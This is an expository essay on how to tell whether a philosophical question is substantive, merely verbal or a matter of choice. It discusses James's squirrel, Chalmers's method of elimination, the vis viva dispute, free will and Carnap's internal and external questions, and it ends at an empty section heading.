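# Misjudging whether a philosophical question is substantive, verbal or a matter of choice

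## Three kinds of question and the ways of confusing them

Philosophers disagree about topics like free will, knowledge and existence, and also about what kind of question each of these raises. A substantive question has an answer that doesn't depend on how people choose to talk. A verbal dispute continues only because two people use a word differently. A question is a matter of choice when both sides know all the facts and only have to pick a concept or a way of speaking. Anyone trying to answer a philosophical question first has to work out which kind it is, because substantive questions call for evidence, verbal ones for checking what the words mean, and matters of choice for a decision. People sometimes look for a deep fact when the dispute is only about a word, and sometimes dismiss a substantive question as a quibble.

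The standard illustration comes from *Pragmatism* (1907), in which the American philosopher William James describes returning from a walk to find his camping party arguing about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man on the far side runs round the tree to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, so the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The camp was evenly split, and each side wanted James's vote.

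James pointed out that the answer depends on what "going round" the squirrel means. The man does go round it if that means being to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, and then to the north again. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Everyone in the camp agreed on how the man and the squirrel moved. Once the two senses are distinguished, each side can accept the other's answer, and no further fact about the tree could support one over the other.

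One or two campers called this a "shuffling evasion" and said that they had meant plain English "round". David Chalmers considers this case in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Suppose both sides mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean, and that meaning is one of James's two senses. Then one side is right and the other is wrong. The losing side has misunderstood an English phrase, but it knows how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because he defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement.

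### What settles each kind

A substantive question is one whose answer depends on more than what the words mean or which framework (a set of rules for speaking about some kind of thing) people adopt. For example, two people at a stop may disagree about whether the last bus has gone. They can settle the matter by checking a timetable or waiting long enough, but not by redefining "bus". In philosophy the evidence is more often an argument than an observation, but it still has to bear on the subject rather than the vocabulary.

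Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, illustrates a verbal dispute with an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native speaker of German, says that there are far fewer, because he assumes that the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German *Billion* does. The two do not disagree about the size of the world's population, and asking each of them what he means by "billion" would quickly end the dispute.

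A matter of choice is a question that people settle by adopting a concept or a framework. Their reasons can be better or worse, but the reasons do not make the choice true or false. In *Modeling Metadisputes*, Alexander Kocurek imagines two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet. Ann calls it a planet because it has the right size and shape. Ben replies that Haumea has very similar properties. Ann says that Haumea doesn't count because it is in the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune that also contains Pluto. Ben finds the rule arbitrary. They may know every relevant astronomical fact, and even that they use "planet" differently. They carry on because they are trying to decide how to classify Pluto. More observations will not help them decide, but asking what the category is for might.

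One objection to treating choices as a separate kind comes from Chalmers's view that questions about what a word ought to mean are themselves substantive, even if the answers depend on our purposes and values. He is partly right. Whether leaving Pluto out would make astronomy easier to teach is a factual question. If it would, astronomers have a reason to adopt the narrower definition of "planet", but that doesn't make the definition true, and someone with other purposes could weigh the reason differently. Most choices come with factual questions of this sort, and it is useful to separate them from the choice itself.

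The word "verbal" has wider and narrower uses in the literature. Kocurek calls the Pluto argument "wholly verbal" and keeps "merely verbal" for disputes in which people talk past each other, as when one person says that Hera is here, meaning in the city, and another says that she isn't, meaning in the house. Niklas Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, argues that talking past each other and not really disagreeing are two phenomena with an equal claim to be called verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of his paper, Chalmers offers objectors the word "schmerbal" instead, since the label makes no substantive difference. Disputes can be sorted by what would end them. Finding out what each party means ends Fozzy's argument with Guido but not Ann's with Ben.

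### Why the sentence alone does not fix the kind

Chalmers explains that we can't classify sentences as substantive or verbal in themselves, because the same sentence can be at issue in both kinds of dispute. James's campers agreed about all the movements, and their dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel" was verbal. Suppose two other people use "round" in the same way and agree that the man went round some animal, but one thinks it was a squirrel and the other thinks it was a mouse. They can also disagree over "The man goes round the squirrel", but only a better look at the animal will show who is right. The disputes differ because each pair starts from different points of agreement.

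The free will debate may be substantive between some philosophers and verbal between others. Compatibilists say that free will can exist even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and incompatibilists deny this. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson differ about moral responsibility itself, which would make their dispute substantive. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over how much of it "free will" requires. Someone who wants to know whether the debate is verbal therefore has to ask about a particular pair of people. A person thinking alone can do much the same by imagining that two people hold the two answers that tempt her, and asking what they would agree on.

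Many disputes are only partly about words. Suppose one camper says that the man went round the squirrel, meaning that he passed to its north, east, south and west. Another denies it, taking "went round" to mean that he passed its belly, sides and back, and also believes that the man gave up halfway. Separating the two senses resolves part of the dispute, but the campers still disagree about how far he ran. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal and thinks that many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal.

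Some philosophers classify questions as well as disputes. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Viktoria Knoll, 2021) describes Theodore Sider's account, which relies on candidate meanings, the meanings that would fit our use of a word about equally well. The answer to "Is the pope a bachelor?" is "yes" if a bachelor is an unmarried man and "no" if he must also be eligible to marry. Neither meaning matches the structure of the world better than the other, so Sider counts the question as nonsubstantive. The answer to "Was Kant a bachelor?" is "yes" on both meanings, so that question is substantive. Kevin Richardson (2022) illustrates the role of structure with two other questions. "Do electrons repel one another?" has a most natural candidate answer, while "Is a water glass a cup?" has several equally natural readings that conflict.

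Knoll's main finding is that no strict logical relation holds between this property of questions and being a merely verbal dispute. Fozzy and Guido have a verbal dispute, yet the size of the world's population is a factual matter. Conversely, two people who mean the same thing by "bachelor" might have a factual dispute about whether the pope is one, because one of them believes that he married in secret. *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson, 2014) describes mere verbalness as a kind of defect in a discourse, which seems the right place to put it. Showing that two people are in a verbal dispute gives them a reason to stop arguing, but it does not show that there was nothing to find out.

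### Verbal disputes that matter

Calling a dispute "merely verbal", as Cohnitz spells out, means that it is pointless and that continuing it is a waste of time, whereas calling it "verbal" identifies only its source. Chalmers distinguishes the two because people's lives can depend on the meaning of a word. In law, someone has to decide whether an act counts as "murder" or a union as "marriage". Contracts raise the same problem. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction, and nobody can tell whether he got what he paid for without deciding what counts as an argument.

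Political cases are harder because counting an act as torture or terrorism may gravely change a community's attitude to it, even if a philosopher could easily separate several senses of the word. The later paper *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement* lists disputes of this sort from David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), including whether waterboarding is torture and whether a racehorse is an athlete. The waterboarding dispute involves two questions. We can find out what "torture" means in an existing statute, but what the word ought to cover is a matter of choice, and the stakes are high. Plunkett and Sundell argue that a dispute over which concept to use often does not look like one, even to the speakers.

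A dispute can also be pointless without being verbal. Chalmers's example is a dispute over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. Probably nobody will ever need the answer, but there is one, and agreeing about words wouldn't settle it. The example counts against the lesson James drew from the squirrel. He held that if it makes no practical difference which side is right, the alternatives mean practically the same thing and the dispute is idle. But "odd" and "even" plainly don't mean the same thing here. A dispute's idleness is a reason to ask whether it is verbal, but doesn't show that it is.

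### The six errors

A question of each kind can be mistaken for either of the other two, so there are six possible mistakes. The table gives each a plain name and describes the harm it usually does.

| What the question is | Taken for substantive | Taken for verbal | Taken for a matter of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | No error | Brushing off a fact: people stop looking and lose a truth | Voting on a fact: the convenient answer wins and the evidence goes unread |
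| Verbal | Chasing a word: endless inquiry, since no finding could finish it | No error | Legislating a misunderstanding: people bargain over a definition when one question would have cleared things up |
| A matter of choice | Mistaking a decision for a discovery: false confidence that the other side has its facts wrong | Shrugging at a decision: habit makes the choice and nobody notices | No error |

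Chasing a word and mistaking a decision for a discovery are inflating errors, because both invent a deep factual answer. Brushing off a fact and voting on a fact are deflating errors, because both discard a factual answer that exists. The other two errors confuse a misunderstanding with a decision, without inventing or losing a fact. They are usually less serious, but not always. Chalmers notes that one might want to reserve "free will" for a sense in which people have it, because the phrase helps us judge actions, or for a sense in which they lack it, because the phrase props up retributive punishment. Someone who dismisses the question as semantics leaves that choice to existing usage.

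Philosophers often disagree about whether a dispute is being inflated or deflated. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, tried to dissolve the mind–body problem and the problem of the external world by treating them as verbal disputes. Chalmers shares the method but thinks more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap did. Where they differ, either Carnap has deflated a question of fact or Chalmers has inflated a verbal one. Inflating is easier to catch, because someone who keeps working on a verbal question may eventually notice that they are making no progress, whereas someone who has dismissed a question of fact has no reason to return to it.

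Conceptual engineering, the work of assessing concepts and proposing which ones to use, also has a place in the table. It is easy to mistake for conceptual analysis, which tries to find out what an existing concept is and what it applies to. A philosopher may announce what knowledge "really is" when she is recommending a better concept. If she or her readers take the recommendation for a report, they have mistaken a decision for a discovery, which is an inflating error. The opposite error is to treat a report about our present concept as a proposal that one may decline. This is a case of voting on a fact, even if the fact concerns only how we think and speak.

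### The order of the checks

The first thing to check is whether the dispute is verbal. The simplest way is to ask the parties to state their disagreement without the contested word, which Chalmers has developed into a procedure called the method of elimination. This check comes first because it takes little effort and because the later checks are hard to run on a sentence that the parties understand differently. If the dispute is only partly verbal, the method also separates out the part that needs more work.

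The next thing to check is the framework, because some disputes persist even after both sides have distinguished the senses of their words. Cohnitz discusses an example from Chalmers in which two apples lie on a bare table. Humans count two objects, while Martians count three because they treat the pair as a further object. Even if they agree to speak of two "h-objects" and three "m-objects", the human may insist that there really are no m-objects, and the Martian that the h-objects are not all there is. If each side has its own basic concept of existence, neither can express the other's claim in its own terms. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement and counts it as neither substantive nor merely verbal. To recognize such a case, one has to ask whether the answer depends on the rules for talking about objects that each side has already adopted. Carnap raised this question with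 his linguistic frameworks.

The last check is whether anyone is proposing a concept or framework, and not just describing how things are. A dispute that has turned out to be about words should still go through this check. If Ann and Ben stopped using the word "planet", they would have no astronomy left to argue about, but they still have a reason to argue about how to use the word. Checking for choice last also makes the parties less likely to treat a factual question as a matter of choice, since they have already had two chances to notice that it is factual. If someone is proposing a concept or framework, the parties should say what it is for and give their reasons. Any question that remains needs evidence and argument about the subject itself.

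## Testing whether a dispute is only about words

James settled the squirrel dispute by distinguishing two senses of "going round". Distinguishing senses is harder with most philosophical words. People who use "knowledge" or "justice" competently often cannot define the word, so they may be unable to tell whether they mean the same thing by it. For such cases, Chalmers recommends the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and see whether they can still disagree, so nobody has to define it first. The procedure has four steps.

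1. Ban the contested word, along with any expression that both sides accept as a synonym or close relative.
2. Using only the remaining vocabulary, look for a sentence that one party accepts and the other rejects. This new disagreement has to be part of the original one, so that settling it would at least partly settle the original.
3. If the parties may understand some word in the new sentence differently, ban that word too and repeat.
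4. Read off the result. If a disagreement remains and it is clearly not about words, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties now have a clearer sentence to argue about. If they agree about every relevant sentence they can find, the dispute was probably wholly verbal.

Chalmers uses the question of whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy as an example of a dispute that agreement about meaning would not end. Two people who avoided the words "killed", "murdered" and "assassinated" could still disagree about whether Oswald fired the shots that hit Kennedy. Ann and Ben, the astronomers arguing about Pluto, would have no such disagreement left if they avoided the word "planet".

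The method is also useful when nobody is arguing. A compatibilist who has to state her view without the phrase "free will" must say exactly what she thinks people can have in a deterministic world. It is also worth testing agreements this way, since two people may accept a sentence only because they understand it differently. Chalmers calls this mere verbal agreement. It is easy to miss because no disagreement prompts the two people to check what they mean.

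### Questions of the form "What is X?"

Many philosophical questions take the form "What is X?", where X might be knowledge, justice or art. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes affect the literature on almost all of these questions, and he adapts the method to them with what he calls the subscript gambit. When two parties disagree about what X is, they stop using "X" and introduce two terms. "X₁" stands for whatever the first party said X was, and "X₂" for whatever the second party said. They then look for a disagreement about X₁ or X₂ that would help settle the original dispute.

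Suppose two philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. One says that a belief is justified if it is rationally grounded in evidence available to the believer (justified₁). The other says that it is justified if the believer formed it by a method that tends to produce true beliefs (justified₂). A man who grew up among convincing liars might have many beliefs that are justified₁ but not justified₂. If the philosophers agree about this man, and also agree that justified₁ beliefs go with having good reasons and justified₂ beliefs with getting things right, Chalmers concludes that their dispute was very likely verbal. But if they disagree about which kind of justification a juror needs before she may vote to convict, they still have something to argue about, and the answer will not depend on what "justified" means.

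People can be wrong about what their own words mean, so subscripts based on their definitions can be wrong too. Cohnitz imagines two speakers. One thinks "bachelor" means a man, married or not, and the other thinks it means an unmarried person of either sex. If both apply the word only to unmarried men, they share a meaning that neither has described correctly. They could discover this by considering particular people and asking whether each is a bachelor. Trying some cases this way is worthwhile before turning two stated definitions into X₁ and X₂, because the parties may be closer in meaning than their definitions suggest.

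### Why the method is only a heuristic

Chalmers calls the method a heuristic because it doesn't define a verbal dispute or work mechanically. It couldn't serve as a definition, since anyone using it has to judge whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal. But people can use it to judge unclear cases with the help of clear ones.

A finding that a dispute is wholly verbal is also less secure than a finding that it is not. One sentence that the parties factually disagree about is enough to show that the dispute is not wholly verbal, but if they find no such sentence, it may only be that nobody has thought of it yet. The language may also lack the words to state the disagreement. If its only predicate were "tall", speakers who banned that word could not state any disagreement about a person's height, but they might still have one. Chalmers thinks that in English this happens only with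 words for especially basic concepts, which give rise to bedrock disputes.

Step 2 requires the new disagreement to be part of the original one, but the new sentence does not have to paraphrase the old one. On a strict reading, the parties must disagree about the old sentence partly because they disagree about the new one. It can be hard to tell which disagreement explains the other, so Chalmers also offers a looser reading. The new disagreement is part of the old one if reasonable parties who came to agree that the new sentence was true would also agree that the old one was true, and if they came to agree that the new sentence was false, they would also agree that the old one was false.

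The looser reading would count hardly any dispute as verbal, because people can nearly always go on to disagree about who decides what a word means or whether to respect tradition. Suppose two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet both let the president of an astronomical society decide what "planet" means, and both know which definition a certain Dr. Lee prefers. They disagree only about whether Dr. Lee is the president. Settling that would settle whether to call Pluto a planet, but only by settling what the word means. Chalmers therefore excludes sentences that bear on the dispute only through the meaning of the banned word.

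A leftover dispute about usage may still be worth having. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* describes a New York tax rule that counts burritos as sandwiches and so subjects them to a sales tax of nearly 9%. Like Ann and Ben, two people can know all the relevant facts about burritos and still disagree about what to call a sandwich. Kocurek regards this as a practical disagreement between incompatible plans for using the word. If the two are legislators revising the tax, they have a decision to make. But they don't disagree about burritos, so the method should still classify their original dispute as verbal.

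Even with the exclusion in place, applying the looser reading sometimes turns up a factual disagreement alongside a dispute that was wholly verbal. The following example has a structure that Chalmers describes. Jo says that Sue lives near the bank, meaning the river bank. Mo denies it, meaning a bank that holds money. They agree that she lives near the river and nowhere near a money bank. But Jo also believes that she lives in the harbour district, and Mo disagrees. If Jo gave up that belief, he would no longer think that she lived near the river. If Mo came to share it, he would infer that she lived near a money bank, because he thinks the harbour is full of them. Agreeing about the harbour would therefore make them agree about the sentence, even though their dispute had nothing to do with the harbour. Chalmers thinks such cases do little damage in practice, because the parties at least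 end up discussing a real disagreement.

### Competing definitions of a verbal dispute

People can use the method without agreeing on exactly what a verbal dispute is. Knoll finds wide agreement that the parties to a merely verbal dispute use at least one key expression differently and do not disagree about the subject under discussion. Turning this into a definition has proved difficult.

On one proposal, a dispute is verbal if each party has a definition that makes the contested sentence equivalent to a different sentence, and the parties agree about both of those sentences. Chalmers thinks that this is normally enough, but that a dispute can be verbal without it. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that Linnaeus separates whales from fish because of their lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus may agree on all the facts about whales, and their dispute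 can be verbal even if neither has a clear definition of "fish".

A more common proposal drops the definitions and counts a dispute as verbal when the parties use one sentence to express two different propositions and agree about both. This fails for speakers who defer to their community about what a word means. Cohnitz repeats a case from Balcerak Jackson in which Rolf and Scooter have just seen a film with Burt Lancaster and Kirk Douglas. Rolf, who has mixed up the actors' names, says that Kirk Douglas was menacing, thinking of Lancaster. Scooter replies that Douglas wasn't menacing but Lancaster was. "Kirk Douglas" refers to Kirk Douglas even when Rolf says it, so Scooter denies the proposition that Rolf asserts, even though they agree about the film.

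Chalmers's broad definition handles this case, because it requires only that the dispute arise wholly from a disagreement about meaning. Cohnitz has two objections to it. First, the definition works best if speakers always have at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean, but young children seem to use words competently before they have the concepts such beliefs require. Second, Rolf presumably believes that "Kirk Douglas" refers to Kirk Douglas, just as Scooter does, so it is unclear what they disagree about. Chalmers has a rougher alternative that avoids the first objection. On this alternative, a dispute is verbal if the parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word's meaning.

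Deference also makes it unclear whether some disputes should count as verbal. Kocurek imagines two people who both plan to use "planet" however the International Astronomical Union defines it, but who have different beliefs about that definition. Their dispute about Pluto looks verbal because they interpret "planet" differently, but it also looks factual because they have the same plan for using the word and disagree only about what the astronomers decided. Kocurek offers an account for each answer and sees no need to choose between them.

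Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines a merely verbal dispute without appealing to beliefs about meaning. The parties are sincere and seem to disagree, but they do not disagree about the subject matter. They only seem to because they use some part of language differently. Cohnitz objects that the parties may seem to disagree only to outsiders. On one historical reading, Carnap and W. V. Quine agreed about how to find out what exists and differed only over whether to call this "ontology". If both knew that they agreed, later readers might see a dispute, but neither man would have thought he was in one.

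Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins gives no principled way of identifying a dispute's subject matter. In his example, Aidan and Evan are at opposite ends of a pub table during a conversation about the American primaries. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says that it was 69.8%. Both are correct, because Aidan is talking about Alaska and Evan about Hawaii. We can tell that their subjects differ only because we already know which elections they have in mind.

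Miller also discusses a definition by the philosopher Inga Vermeulen, which relies on what speakers intend to convey. Under this definition, the parties to a verbal dispute use the same sentence to convey different things, have no conflicting beliefs about those things, and each mistakenly think that the other is denying what they mean. The definition fits Rolf and Scooter, but Miller points out that it doesn't fit Aidan and Evan, because they do not assert and deny the same sentence.

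Miller's definition uses Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground, which is roughly what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. In a merely verbal dispute, both parties' claims are already common ground, but differences in how they use language keep them from noticing. Miller thinks this definition also handles devil's advocates better than Jenkins's does. A lecturer who doesn't believe in universals (properties that many things can share) may defend them to make a student think. Jenkins counts him as insincere, so his dispute cannot be merely verbal, although she can say that it would have been if he had meant what he said. On Miller's definition the dispute can be merely verbal, because the lecturer only has to accept universals for the length of the conversation.

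However, common ground seems to require too much agreement. Miller supposes that Evan thinks Aidan has misspoken. If Evan instead thinks Aidan is wrong about Hawaii, she does not believe he accepts the correct figure, so the figure is no longer common ground. People in a verbal dispute usually think the other side is wrong. Guido, for example, thought Fozzy had badly overestimated the world's population.

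Becker argues that the dispute over how to define "verbal dispute" is itself verbal. The competing definitions classify some cases differently, but someone using the method of elimination can often ignore the differences. Rolf and Scooter will find that they agree if they point at the actors on the screen and use no names. So will Aidan and Evan if they say "Alaska" and "Hawaii" instead of "the election".

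### The dispute over "force"

A long dispute in physics is a good test of the method because it was about both words and facts. In the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, followers of Descartes and followers of Leibniz disagreed about how to measure the "force" of a moving body. The Cartesians multiplied the body's size by its speed (mv in modern notation), while Leibniz multiplied it by the square of the speed (mv²).

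In 1686 Leibniz published a short paper on what he called a notable error of Descartes. He compared a body of weight 1 that falls 4 units with a body of weight 4 that falls 1 unit. Galileo had shown that a falling body's speed increases with the square root of the distance fallen, so the first body reaches the bottom at twice the speed of the second. Leibniz assumed that each body gains just enough force to climb back to its starting height. He also assumed that lifting a weight of 1 through 4 units takes as much force as lifting a weight of 4 through 1 unit. On these assumptions the two bodies must have the same force, which agrees with their values of mv² (4 and 4) but not with their values of mv (2 and 4).

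| | Light body | Heavy body |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 4 |
| Distance fallen | 4 | 1 |
| Speed at the bottom | 2 | 1 |
| Weight × speed (mv) | 2 | 4 |
| Weight × speed squared (mv²) | 4 | 4 |
| Time taken to fall, or to climb back | 2 | 1 |
| Weight × time | 2 | 4 |
| Weight × distance | 4 | 4 |

The abbé Catelan, replying for the Cartesians, objected that Leibniz had ignored time. The light body takes twice as long to fall as the heavy one. Multiplying each weight by the time gives 2 and 4, the Cartesian figures, while multiplying it by the distance gives Leibniz's 4 and 4.

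If both sides stop using the word "force" and call mv force₁ and mv² force₂, they can accept every number in the table. Force₁ tracks how long a body can keep climbing against its own weight, and force₂ tracks how far it can climb. If the dispute had been only about which of these should be called "force", it would have been wholly verbal.

But the two sides also disagreed about what stays constant when bodies collide, and they can state that disagreement without the word "force". Descartes claimed in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) that the total of size times speed in the world never changes, whichever way the bodies move. Suppose a perfectly elastic body of weight 1 moving at speed 3 strikes a perfectly elastic body of weight 2 at rest. According to Descartes's rules, the light body should bounce back at speed 3 and the heavy one should stay where it is. In fact the light body bounces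 back at speed 1 and the heavy one moves off at speed 2. The total of weight times speed rises from 3 to 5, while the total of weight times speed squared stays at 9. Descartes's prediction would be wrong on any definition of "force".

The total of Leibniz's quantity, mv², can also change in a collision. If a lump of clay of weight 1 and speed 2 sticks to an equal lump at rest, the two move off together at speed 1, and the total falls from 4 to 2. Leibniz replied that the missing force had passed into the small parts of the clay. The total of mv stays constant here, and in the elastic collision too if motion to the left counts as negative, but Descartes's total ignored direction. These claims are about how bodies behave, and they were part of the original dispute because both sides wanted "force" to measure something that nature conserves.

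Jean le Rond d'Alembert, in his *Treatise on Dynamics* (1743), dismissed the question as either a futile metaphysical discussion or a mere dispute of words. He argued that we have a clear idea of force only when the word stands for some effect, so everyone may choose how to measure it. His verdict is fair for the table but leaves out the collisions, and historians of science have objected to it. Carolyn Iltis's *Leibniz and the Vis Viva Controversy* (1971) treats the quarrel as one about what the universe conserves. *Vis viva*, or "living force", was Leibniz's name for mv². Larry Laudan's *The Vis Viva Controversy, a Post-Mortem* (1968) argues that d'Alembert's book did not end the controversy.

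The dispute over the "force" of moving bodies was partly verbal, and how much so depended on who was arguing. Descartes and Leibniz disagreed about what collisions conserve. Two physicists of d'Alembert's time who agreed about every collision would have had little left to discuss except the word "force". Some of their contemporaries still had factual disagreements about whether perfectly hard bodies exist and what would happen if they collided.

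### Free will and determinism

The test also gives different results for different people in the free will debate. If P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson banned the term "free will", they would probably still disagree about moral responsibility, as Chalmers suggests. Banning "moral responsibility" as well would help check whether this disagreement is substantive.

Smart and Pereboom might both say that determinism allows a limited degree of responsibility but rules out a higher degree that would make wrongdoers deserve retributive punishment. They would then disagree only about how to use the phrase "free will."

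Chalmers thinks that for other philosophers, such as John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, the central question is whether a person could have done otherwise. Someone checking a dispute of this kind should then ban "could" too. One side may mean that the person would have acted differently if she had wanted to, while the other may mean that she might have acted differently even with exactly the same past and laws of nature. If they agree about when each of these is true, and about what follows for praise and blame, their dispute is also verbal.

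Changing the vocabulary early can help show whether a dispute is verbal. Cohnitz discusses Greta and Hanna, two characters the philosopher Jeffrey Goodman invented to show that people with different conceptions of free will can still communicate. Greta thinks that free choices cannot be determined by earlier events, while Hanna, a compatibilist, thinks they can. When Greta offers a kleptomaniac as a counterexample to Hanna's view, Hanna takes the same case to confirm it. Cohnitz doubts that they can make progress this way, and recommends distinguishing senses of "acting freely" to see whether the dispute goes away. They could ask whether the kleptomaniac would have stopped if a police officer had been watching, and whether he deserves punishment. If they agree about both, they probably mean different things by "freely", but if they disagree about punishment, they have a substantive disagreement.

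### "But which one is really X?"

Some people who have worked through the subscripts will say that they still disagree. They accept everything the other side says about X₁ and X₂ but want to know which is really X. Chalmers considers a dispute between two physicalists. One defines physicalism as the view that everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would mention (physicalism₁). The other adds that none of these properties may be mental (physicalism₂). If a completed physics had to mention a mental property, physicalism₁ might be true but physicalism₂ would be false. The two can agree about this and still ask which view is really physicalism.

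Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what they are still asking. They may want to know which view best fits how a community uses the word "physicalism", which linguists or sociologists could find out. Or they may want to know which view best fits the concept people ordinarily use, which is a question for psychologists. Once they have answered these questions and agreed about the two views themselves, Chalmers sees nothing important left to settle.

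Chalmers gives similar advice to philosophers who say they are not interested in concepts. Hilary Kornblith, for example, says his account of knowledge describes knowledge itself and does not analyse the concept. Chalmers thinks Kornblith could make the point better by saying which explanatory role he cares about and showing that the thing he describes plays it. It would then not matter whether that thing is "really" knowledge.

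Semantic externalists object to this reply. They hold that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside the speaker's mind, including facts that nobody knows. On their view, "Is physicalism physicalism₁?" is a question about physicalism and not about a word, so it is worth getting right for the same reason as any other question about the world. Chalmers credits Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson with pressing him on this point.

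Chalmers grants that there may be a hidden fact of this kind but denies that it matters. Williamson defends a theory of vagueness on which people start to be tall at an exact height, though nobody can know what it is. Suppose two people who accept this theory agree about a woman's height to the millimetre but disagree about whether she is tall. One of them is right, and the other is wrong only about where the word "tall" applies.

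He also compares two questions that seem pointless until something depends on the answer. One is whether physicalism is physicalism₁, which would matter if someone offered a prize that pays out only if it is. People who already agree about everything else could settle who wins by finding out how "physicalism" is used. The other is the exact position of a particular particle, which would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on it. Research into usage would not tell us where the particle is. This is a good reason to call the first question verbal and the second substantive, even if both have correct answers.

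The prize example doesn't show that knowing the answer has no value in itself. Chalmers supports that conclusion by claiming that it would be "fetishistic" to value this knowledge once we know everything else. An externalist could reject this claim, but she would then have to explain what knowing which view is physicalism would help us understand better about the world, apart from how the word "physicalism" works.

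Chalmers's reply also applies only after the parties have agreed about everything else. Until then, facts about usage can be evidence. If the ordinary word "freedom" refers to the ability to do what one wants, and people value freedom, that is some reason to think this ability is valuable. Chalmers also accepts the protest for a few words. For example, two people may agree about all the consequences of an act and the motives behind it, and still seem to have a real disagreement about whether it was right.

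## Testing whether the answer depends on a framework

Some disputes continue even when neither side may use the contested word. The human, who counted two apples, and the Martian, who counted three, still disagreed after each had a separate term for what the other counted. In such cases, the next question is whether the answer depends on rules for speaking that each side has already adopted.

*Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) gives the best-known account of how an answer might depend on a framework. Carnap wrote it partly to defend himself. His work on meaning referred freely to properties, numbers and propositions, and fellow empiricists, who trace knowledge of the world to experience, accused him of believing in a Platonic realm of abstract things. He wanted to show that someone can use such a language without holding that belief.

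### Carnap's internal and external questions

Anyone who wants to talk about a new kind of thing needs new expressions and rules for using them. Carnap calls such a system a linguistic framework. His framework for the natural numbers has four parts:

1. numerals such as "five", and sentences such as "There are five books on the table";
2. the general term "number", which allows us to say "Five is a number";
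3. words for properties, relations and operations, such as "prime", "greater than" and "plus";
4. variables that range over numbers, the phrases "for every n" and "there is an n such that", and the usual rules of deduction.

The general term and the variables are the essential additions. People can say "I have ten fingers" long before they talk about numbers as things in their own right.

An internal question asks whether something exists within a framework. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to the framework of observable things, and we answer it by looking. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and we answer it by reasoning from the rules. The answer is yes, because 101 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is just over 10, but none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it.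 Carnap calls such answers analytic, meaning that they are true by the rules of the language alone.

"Are there numbers?" can also be an internal question, and then the answer is easily yes, because five is a number. But philosophers who argue at length about numbers are asking whether numbers really exist, and they think we must find out before we are entitled to adopt the framework. Carnap calls this an external question because it concerns the system of numbers as a whole. He denies that it has a true or false answer, for two reasons.

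One reason is that, in science, to recognize something as real is to fit it into the system of things at a particular place and time. We can ask whether King Arthur was real in this sense, but not whether the system itself is. If a philosopher replied that she meant "real" in another sense, Carnap would ask her to explain that sense in the common language of science, which he thinks philosophers have so far failed to do.

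Carnap's other reason is that when one philosopher says that numbers are real and another says that numerals don't name anything, he cannot think of any possible evidence that both would regard as relevant. He therefore treats their question as a pseudo-question until they agree on an interpretation and say what would count as evidence. He leaves this task to the two philosophers, but he does not prove that they could never do it.

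Carnap suggests that people who ask external questions may really be asking whether to use the language, which is a practical question. The answer is a decision, which can be more or less useful but not true or false. For example, physicists describe positions with real numbers, although every measurement gives a rational number (a fraction). Rational coordinates would fit all the measurements, but physicists would have to give up ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not a fraction. Observation has more influence on the choice of three spatial dimensions. Carnap thinks it might be advisable to use four if someone confirmed that a ball had left a sealed box, as people have reported from séances.

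Facts therefore bear on the decision, and we can investigate how well a language works. But Carnap warns against treating a language's success as evidence that the things it describes are real. The success of our ordinary talk about physical objects, for example, is only a reason to keep talking that way.

One sentence can express several of these questions. Carnap distinguishes three readings of "Are there (really) space-time points?" A space-time point here is a set of four coordinates, three for place and one for time. In *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited*, Eklund (2023) adds the reading that Carnap rejects.

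| What the speaker may be asking | How to answer |
|---|---|
| Are there any points, by the rules of the coordinate language? | Apply the rules. The answer is a trivial yes. |
| Shall we adopt the coordinate language? | Make a decision. |
| Would the language be useful, given what we experience? | Gather evidence. The answer is a matter of degree. |
| Are the points real, apart from any language and its uses? | Carnap thinks there is nothing to answer. |

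Some critics worry that Carnap makes the choice of a framework irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* quotes Alexander George, who argues that on Carnap's view there are no reasons until a framework supplies rules of reasoning, so reasons cannot guide the choice between frameworks. On Howard Stein's reading of Carnap, by contrast, our knowledge informs our values, our values guide our choice of framework, and we keep adjusting both. The case of rational coordinates supports Stein, because people who already know some geometry have a good reason to reject these coordinates even though no measurement shows that they are false.

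### Whether English is a framework

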